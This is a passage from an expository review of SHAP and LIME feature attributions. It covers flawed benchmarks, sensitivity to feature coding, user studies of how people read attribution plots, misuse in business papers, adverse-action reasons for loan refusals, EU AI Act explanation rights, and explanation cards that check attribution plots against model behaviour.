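|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The first input is 1 | 0.1 |
| The second input is 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

The exact SHAP values are −0.45 for the first input and −0.05 for the second, although changing either input alone would change the output. As in the example from Janzing and colleagues, the input with the more common value gets less credit. Ayad and colleagues sampled their two features around different averages, so correct SHAP values could be unequal in their tests too.

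A similar problem arises when the output depends only on the first feature. If the two features had a correlation of 0.9, Ayad and colleagues set the correct importance of the second to 0.9. With no noise in the data, the decision tree they trained at this correlation did not use the second feature and was still 100% accurate. A method that gave the second feature zero importance would have described the tree correctly but received a lower score. The test therefore does not separate what the model uses from what is informative in the data, a problem that also came up in the dispute over conditional SHAP values.

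Ayad and colleagues advise against using LIME on data with irrelevant features, because it gave the irrelevant feature too much importance. They compared the absolute values of the attributions, which may have contributed to this result. Taking absolute values turns small random errors around zero into small positive numbers, so an irrelevant feature always appears to have some importance.

Kim and colleagues tested direction as well as importance. They built a formula with features whose roles were known. Two features had a steady effect in one direction, one had a symmetric effect like the U-shaped example, and two had an effect only in combination. The rest were copies or mixtures of other features, or noise. They built a φ-table from exact SHAP values and counted a feature as having a clear direction if the confidence interval for its regression coefficient excluded zero.

 

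Over 100 repetitions, 56% of the top features had no clear direction. The regression always gave the two steady features the right sign. Kim and colleagues deliberately included many features without a direction of their own, so the 56% is not an estimate for real models. The team then trained random forests on seven real data sets, with 20 repetitions for each.

| Data set | Top features with no clear direction | Variation in the outputs that the regression reproduces |
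|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 19% | 96% |
| Airfoil noise | 0% | 64% |
| Bike sharing | 36% | 40% |
| California housing | 12% | 80% |
| Power plant output | 0% | 98% |
| Concrete strength | 2% | 61% |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 12% | 93% |

The average for the seven data sets is about 12%, so most of the important features in these models had an overall direction. Exceptions were still common in the bike-sharing model.

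A clear direction in this table is only an average trend. For concrete strength, almost every top feature had a clear direction, but the regression accounted for only 61% of the variation in the model's outputs. A feature that raises the output in most cases could still lower it in a particular case.

The coefficients can also change with the sample. When Kim and colleagues resampled the California housing data, the coefficients changed by an average of 65% of their original size, compared with 1% to 13% for the other data sets. Anyone who adds a direction to a SHAP ranking should therefore check its stability separately, even when the regression fits fairly well.

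### How people code the features

Rankings also depend on decisions made before calculating attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a dataset with two columns, "smoker" and "non-smoker", for the same fact. An explanation can then attribute a person's low cancer risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker. The reader has to add the two attributions together to measure the importance of that fact.

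Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of grouping ages into ranges. They used census records for 46,144 people in Virginia and trained tree models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some models received exact ages and others age ranges. For some people, age's importance rank changed by up to 20 places. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. A shift of 20 places is possible with only eight features in the data set because the model's input has a separate column for each category of job, education and so on.

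Age became less important on average when it was divided into fewer ranges. This drop can accurately describe the new model, because Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each set of ranges, and a model given only whether someone is over 50 has less information about age to use. Some age groups' rankings changed much more than others'.

Race showed the same sensitivity. Putting everyone who was not Asian into one category reduced the average importance of race and the share of people for whom it ranked first. But among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average SHAP value was higher than before, which an average over everyone would not show.

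In one example, Hwang and colleagues used the same model and SHAP software throughout but changed how one person's age was recorded. With the exact age, age ranked first in the explanation. They then divided the ages into 12 equal ranges, each only about six years wide, and replaced the person's age with the median age in the range. This small change moved age from first to fifth place, although the model still predicted a low income.

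## Experiments with people who read attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions by applying a fixed rule to them. A person who reads an explanation of her own loan decision also knows her income and has some idea of what lenders look for, so she may do better than the rule, though she may do worse if she misunderstands the attribution plot.

### Predicting what a model will do

The main way to test readers is simulation, in which participants predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, they see a case and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, its output and an explanation, and predict the output after a stated change to the case. Some studies instead ask participants to find a change that alters the output.

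Counterfactual simulation is the more direct test of whether people understand a feature's role. Participants can make two kinds of mistake. Someone who sees the approved loan applicant's SHAP plot may wrongly conclude that she would still get the loan with a poor history, because the plot does not show how far her score would fall. Someone who says that her debt raised her score has misread the plot, which marks debt with a minus sign. More information could prevent the first mistake, while the second calls for a clearer plot or better instructions.

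### Finding a feature the model should not use

The best-known experiment on LIME was a success. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They looked at ten predictions, including a husky in snow that the model called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that had contributed most to each prediction.

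| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is too large to be due to chance. Some of it could come from looking at the photographs a second time, because no comparison group saw them again without explanations.

In two further experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning examined classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist ones. One classifier relied on incidental clues such as authors' names. It was 94.0% accurate on texts from the same source as its training data but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages. A cleaned-up version scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the original source would have picked the worse classifier. Participants who saw explanations of both usually picked the better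 one. Other participants marked words that the worse classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, retrained versions did much better on the new pages.

These results limit the case against attributions. People can find an unwanted feature if they know which features the model used and can judge which ones it should use. The direction of a feature's effect is also easier to interpret here than in a table of incomes and ages. A visible patch or a word in a text can only be removed, so a positive LIME coefficient means that removing it tends to lower the output. The students were not asked to predict what the model would do with a new photograph.

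### Whether explanations improve predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. They never saw an explanation of a case they had to predict, because a LIME explanation includes an estimate of the output and would have revealed the answer. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered case, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. Half of the alterations changed the model's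 prediction.

Besides LIME, the students tested anchors and three other kinds of explanation. Prototypes show a similar known case. The "decision boundary" method, a kind of counterfactual explanation, lists edits that lead to a different prediction. The composite combines all the others. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | Census records, both tests | Forward test, both data sets | Counterfactual test, both data sets |
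|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

LIME's gain on the census records, from a starting accuracy of about 71%, is the clearest evidence that an attribution can help people predict a model's output, but it is not very strong. If none of the explanations worked, ten comparisons would still produce at least one p-value as low as LIME's 0.014 about 13% of the time. The gain also combines the forward and counterfactual tests, so it does not show how much LIME helped people predict the effect of changing a census record. In the counterfactual test, the intervals are too wide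 to show whether LIME or the decision boundary method helped more.

One of the film reviews shows how an omission can mislead a careful reader. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", and the rating became negative. For the original review, LIME had given five words weights of less than 0.04 each, on top of a baseline of 0.91. Those weights suggest that the rating would stay positive without all five words, but they cannot show the effect of adding "devoid". Across the types of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

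Researchers can test whether people overlook information in an explanation by giving the same explanation to a program and comparing its accuracy with theirs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to predict a model's outputs from cases and their LIME explanations. It was 94% to 100% accurate, compared with 82% for Hase and Bansal's students on the census records. The gap doesn't show that the students missed something, because the program saw the explanation of the case it had to predict and the students' figure includes the counterfactual test. Some researchers now use language models in place of participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict outputs without using the explanations.

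### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured the satisfaction of 20 users, and *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) asked participants which of two texts based on SHAP values they understood better. Someone who confidently misreads an explanation can still report being satisfied with it or understanding it better.

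Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had made its prediction, and compared the ratings with accuracy. On the census records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. This interval is consistent with a modest link, but the ratings were not a good guide to which explanations helped. The composite averaged 5.1 on the census records, close to LIME's 5.4, yet it barely improved accuracy.

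In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants looked at photographs that showed only the parts an explanation had marked as important. They chose the paper's own method as the best explanation in 60% of trials and Grad-CAM, a rival method, in 15%, although they named the object correctly slightly more often with Grad-CAM (92% against 90%). The paper calls this forward simulation, but participants named the object rather than predicting what the model would call it, so the test mainly shows whether the visible parts are recognisable.

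### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists at a technology company examine an income model. Five used SHAP plots, and the other six used plots of an additive model, which show how each feature's contribution changes with its value.

Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed this problem. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot left nothing out here, and the participant accepted the model's odd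 behaviour because the plot showed it.

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how well they could read the plots. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant on plots of single predictions, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand it at all. For plots of a single feature and plots of overall importance, 1.9% gave an accurate description. These were written answers, so some people may have understood more than they wrote down.

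About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real plots, but the survey did not find them less willing to deploy it.

Participants answered multiple-choice questions more accurately with the additive model's plots than with SHAP's. The plots contained the answers to the questions, such as which feature ranked third, so the errors were misreadings. The survey did not ask participants to predict what would happen if a feature changed.

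### Questions that a SHAP plot cannot answer

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) separated the two causes of error by asking some questions that an explanation could answer and some that it could not. They interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw a SHAP plot, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, which show how one person's score changes as one feature varies.

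Participants generally read the ranking and the signs in the SHAP plot correctly. But four of the nine also used a feature's contribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed. One thought that three features with negative contributions must have low values and that the applicant should therefore raise them. This would be good advice about a low income, but a loan applicant with a large debt who followed it would borrow more.

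All nine people understood that the applicant had to make the changes suggested by the counterfactual explanation together, but seven wrongly assumed that the features to be changed were the most important ones for the original score. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some people used one explanation to confirm what they had wrongly concluded from another.

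The signs in the SHAP plot made the mistake about direction possible. A plot without signs might prevent it, but it would also hide whether each feature had helped or hurt. None of these experiments compared signed and unsigned versions of the same plot, so they cannot show which would mislead people less.

### Telling people what a plot leaves out

Xuan and colleagues then tested written guidance in an online study of 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP plots. One group had only the plot and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the plot could not be used to answer one and why. For a third group, the chatbot then added another explanation that could be used to answer the question.

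Everyone took a test on two new applicants and could not use the chatbot. Four of the ten questions were about rankings and signs, and the SHAP plots contained the answers. For the other six, including what would happen if a feature rose, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages for all ten questions and for the first four.

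| Group | Correct when the plot had the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and note | 68% | 37% |
| Chatbot explains the plot's limits | 79% | 50% |
| Chatbot also adds a second explanation | 80% | 73% |

Without the chatbot, people got about a third of the questions wrong when the plot contained the answer, and they usually failed to realise when it did not.

The full chatbot raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 36 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be 18 to 54 points even if each person had got all six right or all six wrong, the case in which the estimate is most uncertain. On the same assumption, the interval for explaining the limits alone is −6 to +31 points. People also did better on the questions that the plot could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

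The groups with a chatbot took about six minutes longer over the study, so part of the gain may come from spending more time with the explanations. The test also measured whether people recognised the plot's limits, not whether they could predict the model's output, so someone who used common sense to work out that a better payment record would raise the score lost a mark.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that anyone who provides an explanation also state which conclusions it supports. In their example, a refused applicant receives a card with advice to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice still holds if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account, but a new job could change the result. The card therefore includes missing information about the model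 as well as reading instructions. The paper supports the proposal with mathematical guarantees and worked examples, which do not show whether applicants would understand the cards.

### When the display does show the direction

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a simplified description of how an AI system classified wines or mushrooms. The description consisted of the weights of a linear model, a decision tree, or both. Unlike a SHAP value, a weight in a linear model gives the direction of a feature's effect. Participants predicted the system's output and, in a separate task, changed one feature to try to change the output.

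Participants did worse at the second task, which requires working backwards from the output to the feature. Weights show the direction of a feature's effect, so a missing direction cannot explain the lower scores of people who saw them, although the linear model may sometimes have been wrong about the system. The two scores are also not quite comparable, because a guess in the first task is right about half the time when there are two possible outputs, while a random change to a random feature in the second may be much less likely to succeed.

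The weights helped most with the wines, whose features had roughly linear effects, and the decision tree helped most with the mushrooms, whose features did not. Linear weights leave out interactions between features, but displays that include them can be hard to read. The participants in *FINCH* (2025), who had a lot of experience in machine learning, tried a tool that shows how features act together and found its display of interactions the hardest part to understand.

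## How attributions are used in published research and in credit decisions

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, data scientists read SHAP plots as part of a test. Business researchers use the same kinds of plot to support published findings, and many of them treat an explanation of a model as a fact about customers or companies.

### Explanations of a model as evidence about the data

Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. Human coders and a language model both classified the papers, and a further review settled their disagreements. SHAP appeared in 94% of the papers and LIME in 13%. Nearly all the papers interpreted how important the features were, and 75.4% interpreted the direction of the features' effects.

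In 42.5% of the papers, researchers treated these explanations as evidence about the data. This was much less common in leading journals (9 of 56 papers) than elsewhere (about 54% of papers). For example, some researchers took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer, or what makes hotel guests satisfied. Another paper recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

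Some of the claims would be wrong even about the model. A typical one is that a variable promotes the outcome if its SHAP value is positive and suppresses it if the value is negative. This confuses the sign of the SHAP value with the direction of the variable's effect.

Another typical claim is that managers should choose features with positive average SHAP values, because these features improve the outcome. In the loan model, managers following this rule would overlook income, which raises every applicant's score but has SHAP values that average to zero.

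### How often the conclusions would be right

Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets with known formulas to test how far SHAP and LIME can be trusted as evidence about data. Each data set had 5,000 cases, and the outcome depended on plain terms, squared terms and products of two features. They trained several kinds of model on each data set, kept the best one, and averaged the results for the five features with the largest attributions.

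To test direction, they changed a feature, recalculated its SHAP value, and checked whether the value moved the same way as the true outcome. Comparing two SHAP values is a fairer test than reading the direction from the sign of one. For LIME, they multiplied the coefficient by a small change in the feature. To test rank, they compared the order of the features in the trained model with their order in the true formula, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

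SHAP and LIME both did well on average, and SHAP did better, but the results were much worse for some data sets. In the worst cases, SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. A researcher with real data has no true formula to compare with, so she can't easily tell whether her data set is one of the bad cases.

The correct answer in the rank test comes from SHAP values calculated on the true formula. The test therefore shows how well the trained model reproduces the formula, but not whether average absolute SHAP values measure importance well.

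More accurate models gave better explanations. An extra five percentage points of accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. But accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation, because equally accurate models can use different features. For each data set, Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three points of one another. In one extreme case, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. A feature's rank typically varied by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Ranks varied most when features were strongly correlated, because a model can then use one in place of another.

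They suggest comparing the explanations of several equally accurate models before trusting any of them. For SHAP, agreement between models had a correlation of 0.79 with getting the ranking right, but only 0.33 with getting the direction right. The low second figure is unsurprising because they measured agreement between rankings of absolute values, which contain no information about direction. Comparing directions across the models would be a better check of direction.

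They advise using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. One team they cite used SHAP to identify production settings that might affect the quality of semiconductors, then tried changing those settings in a factory.

### Two recent papers that rank by absolute value

Researchers who use attributions only to describe the model often still leave out whether a feature raised or lowered its output. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to monitor models that keep learning from new data, such as measurements from a mobile network. The method calculates SHAP values when the data have shifted, and otherwise uses an importance measure for tree models that is faster to compute. On the network data, this cut running time by 55% compared with using SHAP throughout.

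They point out that SHAP values have a sign, but take absolute values because they want each feature's overall contribution and because the measure that needs less computation is never negative. This is sensible if an operator only wants to know which measurements the model relies on, but a shift in the data can also reverse a feature's effect. Suppose a strong signal made the model predict an attack before retraining and normal traffic afterward. The absolute values could be the same both times, and the operator would then see no change.

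*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) also ranks features by average absolute SHAP value, but it reports the directions of their effects too. In the system it describes, a language model scores a text on 19 features, and a logistic regression uses the scores to estimate the risk that the text is misinformation. For short texts, the two top-ranked features are confusing correlation with causation, which raises the estimated risk, and citing references in support of a claim, which lowers it. The paper's beeswarm plots and accompanying text show this difference, which a bar chart of the averages would omit.

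The top feature for long texts, the use of references to challenge other people's claims, is harder to interpret. These references are more common in false texts, but they lower the model's estimate of the risk. Spitale and Germani suggest that, once the model has accounted for other signs of misinformation, the feature's remaining effect reflects the evidence-based criticism found in good journalism.

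That conclusion about texts may be right, but it is drawn from a model's weights. The feature could also be correcting for another one, as the size of a patient's breakfast corrected her glucose reading in Martin and Haufe's example. Its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the scores for manipulative language, so the model could well be using one to adjust the other. In their discussion, Spitale and Germani say that, according to the feature weights, the absence of such references is one of the strongest signs of true information. This matches the raw data, but the model uses the feature in the opposite way.

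### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit. A thread on a bankers' forum, *reg b adverse action*, quotes the main requirement, which is that the lender must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds in its official interpretation that the regulation does not require any particular number of reasons.

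The Bureau also issued two guidance documents on these notices. The 2022 document dealt with lenders who use complex algorithms and, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, covered the use of artificial intelligence in any aspect of a credit decision. The 2023 document dealt with the proper use of the regulation's sample forms.

The 2022 and 2023 documents were among the 67 that the Bureau withdrew in May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May as the date for the 2022 document, and the list in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 one. But as the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains, the withdrawal did not change the statutes, the regulations or the official interpretations. Lenders with complicated models still have to give specific reasons, but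 they no longer have the Bureau's guidance on how the rule applies to those models.

### From attributions to reasons

A reason for refusing an applicant has to be something that counted against her. For example, a loan applicant with a high income, a large debt and a poor repayment history scores 0.5, below the threshold of 0.55. Her SHAP values, measured against all eight applicants, are +0.10 for income, −0.10 for debt and −0.05 for history. If a lender ranked these by absolute value, income would tie with debt for first place, and the lender could tell her that her income was a main reason for the refusal even though it raised her score.

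A lender can avoid this by keeping the signs:

1. Calculate a signed attribution for each feature, relative to a chosen group of reference applicants.
2. Add up the attributions of any columns that record the same fact, so that an important fact doesn't drop down the list because its credit is split.
3. Keep the features that moved the score towards refusal. These have negative attributions if a high score is good, and positive ones if the score is a risk of default.
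4. Rank them by size and take the top few.
5. Replace each one with a standard phrase, known as a reason code, such as "too much existing debt".

This gives the applicant two reasons, her debt and then her history. The lender should use interventional SHAP values to find these reasons. With conditional values, an applicant could be told that she was refused partly for lacking the premium bank account from the earlier example, even though the model doesn't use that feature.

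The reasons also depend on the reference applicants. The table shows the same applicant's SHAP values for five choices.

| Reference applicants | Income | Debt | History | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | Debt, then history |
| The four approved applicants | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.075 | Debt, then history |
| The two who were only just approved, with 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Debt and history equally |
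| One approved applicant with a high income, a large debt and a clean history | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | History |
| One approved applicant with a high income, no large debt and a poor history | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | Debt |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same model and the same person. A lender could tell her that the problem was her history, her debt or both, depending on which reference it chose.

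Lenders have a good reason to compare a refused applicant with approved applicants. She scores lower than anyone the lender approved, so by completeness her attributions must add up to a negative number, which means at least one feature counted against her. Comparing her with all applicants doesn't guarantee this. A strict lender might refuse someone who is slightly better than average on every feature, and the calculation would then produce no reasons for the refusal.

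### Why fixing a listed reason may not be enough

An applicant who receives reasons for a refusal may assume that fixing one of them would get her the loan. That is true of the applicant in the table, because clearing her debt raises her score to 0.7 and a clean history raises it to 0.6.

The applicant with the lowest score needs to improve two of her three features to be approved. If the notice lists her debt and she pays it off but changes nothing else, the lender will refuse her again, even though the debt was a real reason for the first refusal.

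A notice can also leave out a change that would get the applicant approved. Someone whose income is slightly above average gets a positive attribution for income when the lender compares her with all applicants. Income therefore cannot appear among the reasons for denial, even if a small raise would take her over the threshold.

Neither problem makes the notice false. The regulation requires the reasons for the refusal, and a signed attribution is a reasonable way to find them. An applicant who wants to know what to change also needs a counterfactual explanation.

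### What European law asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions made entirely by automated systems. Günther and colleagues cite the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) to support the claim that people subject to these decisions must receive some form of explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what an explanation must cover. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system in most of the high-risk categories listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is then entitled to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where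 other EU law does not already provide it. Günther and colleagues give a refused loan applicant as an example of someone who may have this right.

A list of SHAP values cannot explain the scoring system's role in the lending procedure. The values for a score are the same whether the lender automatically refuses everyone below a threshold or a loan officer weighs the score with other considerations. Signed values can help explain the main elements of the decision, but the threshold is one of those elements, and an attribution of the score doesn't include it.

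Under the EU's amendment to the Act, the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 now apply to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is not one of these requirements, so this date alone does not determine when people can start to use that right.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system's provider to give the organisation that uses it enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards could help providers meet this duty, and that the organisation could then use the cards to build its own explanations for Article 86. This is their reading of the Act, and the European standards bodies are still writing the detailed technical standards.

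### Explanation cards for advice to applicants

An explanation card includes instructions for reading the explanation and the results of checks on how far it holds. Günther and colleagues use an example to show why counterfactual explanations need these checks. A 32-year-old earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year.

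By the time she has saved $14,000, she will be 34 and earning more. The bank's advice was correct for someone who differed from her only in the balance, and the model might treat her new combination of age, income and savings differently. She also assumes that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. A card would show whether these assumptions hold.

One of their cards shows that such assumptions can fail. A model predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The prediction changes if the person gets a master's degree and works at least 32 hours. But the card guarantees this only for education up to a master's degree, so a doctorate could undo the change.

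The model in this example is a single decision tree, which makes the check easy. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs, such as a range of ages and a range of working hours, and everyone in the box gets the same prediction. The card describes the box that contains the suggested change. A random forest combines many trees, so its decisions can change much more irregularly. The range in which the advice holds may then be too small to be useful, although the card would at least show this.

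### When risk seems to rise with age but falls

Their card for SHAP describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. One patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. In a plot of SHAP values for age against the ages of many patients, the values are mostly negative around 43, reach about zero at 53, and keep rising. The doctor might conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

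Günther and colleagues show that the trend in a feature's SHAP values across similar patients can be the opposite of how the model responds when that feature changes for one patient. They trained a model made of 100 small decision trees on hospital records, then plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, but when they changed only that patient's age and ran the model again, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

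This happens because changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. The plot for age doesn't show those changes. A simplified model with two features makes the arithmetic visible. Half of the patients are older and half are younger, and a quarter of each group have angina, a chest pain, when they exercise. The model gives these risks:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
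| No angina | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Angina | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average risk is 0.5. The SHAP values for patients with angina are:

| Patient with angina | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of angina | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | −0.05 | +0.45 | 0.9 |
| Older | +0.05 | +0.15 | 0.7 |

The SHAP value of age rises by 0.10, but the value of angina falls by 0.30, so the risk falls by 0.20. Age gets a higher value for the older patient because SHAP averages over which other facts about the patient are already known. If we don't yet know whether the patient has angina, learning that they are older raises the expected risk, since most patients have no angina and age greatly increases the risk for those patients.

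The beeswarm plot has the same problem. In this model, the older patients' dots are all to the right of the younger patients' dots. The plot does not show that being older lowers the risk for a quarter of patients.

### How the card checks the plot

The card compares the plot with what the model does when someone's age changes. It first takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and plots their SHAP values for age, with a line through the average trend. For each of these patients, the provider then varies the age, reruns the model, and draws the curve

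c(a) = f(a, the patient's other features) − f(x) + φ

where a is the new age, f(x) is the patient's present score and φ is the present SHAP value for age. The last two terms shift the curve so that it passes through the patient's dot in the plot. The card shows the highest and lowest of these curves at each age as two dotted lines.

The trend in the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age if the dotted lines are close together, but the doctor should not use it for that purpose if they are far apart. In the simplified model, the SHAP values at the older age are between +0.05 and +0.25, but the dotted lines are at −0.25 and +0.35. The wide gap shows that some patients' risk would fall and others' would rise.

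When Günther and colleagues trained an additive model, the plot matched the change in the prediction exactly, as it should. They also prove that if a model's SHAP values in a region barely depend on other features, the model is close to additive there. If the variation due to other features is at most ε for each SHAP value, an additive model can match the predictions with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the bound is 100ε, so the guarantee is useful only when the variation is very small.

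The plot of similar patients also lets a doctor check whether one SHAP value is typical. With a random forest of very deep trees, some patients of almost the same age had positive SHAP values for age and others had negative ones, which a doctor could not have known from one patient's value alone.

The "similar" patients can differ widely. In one of the cards, the 50 nearest patients are all men, but their ages range from 29 to 62 and their cholesterol levels from 157 to 325. The dotted lines cover the whole group, so they can be far apart even if the model behaves simply for the patient the doctor is treating. That patient's own curve is enough to show the doctor how age affects the prediction, and it requires no SHAP values.
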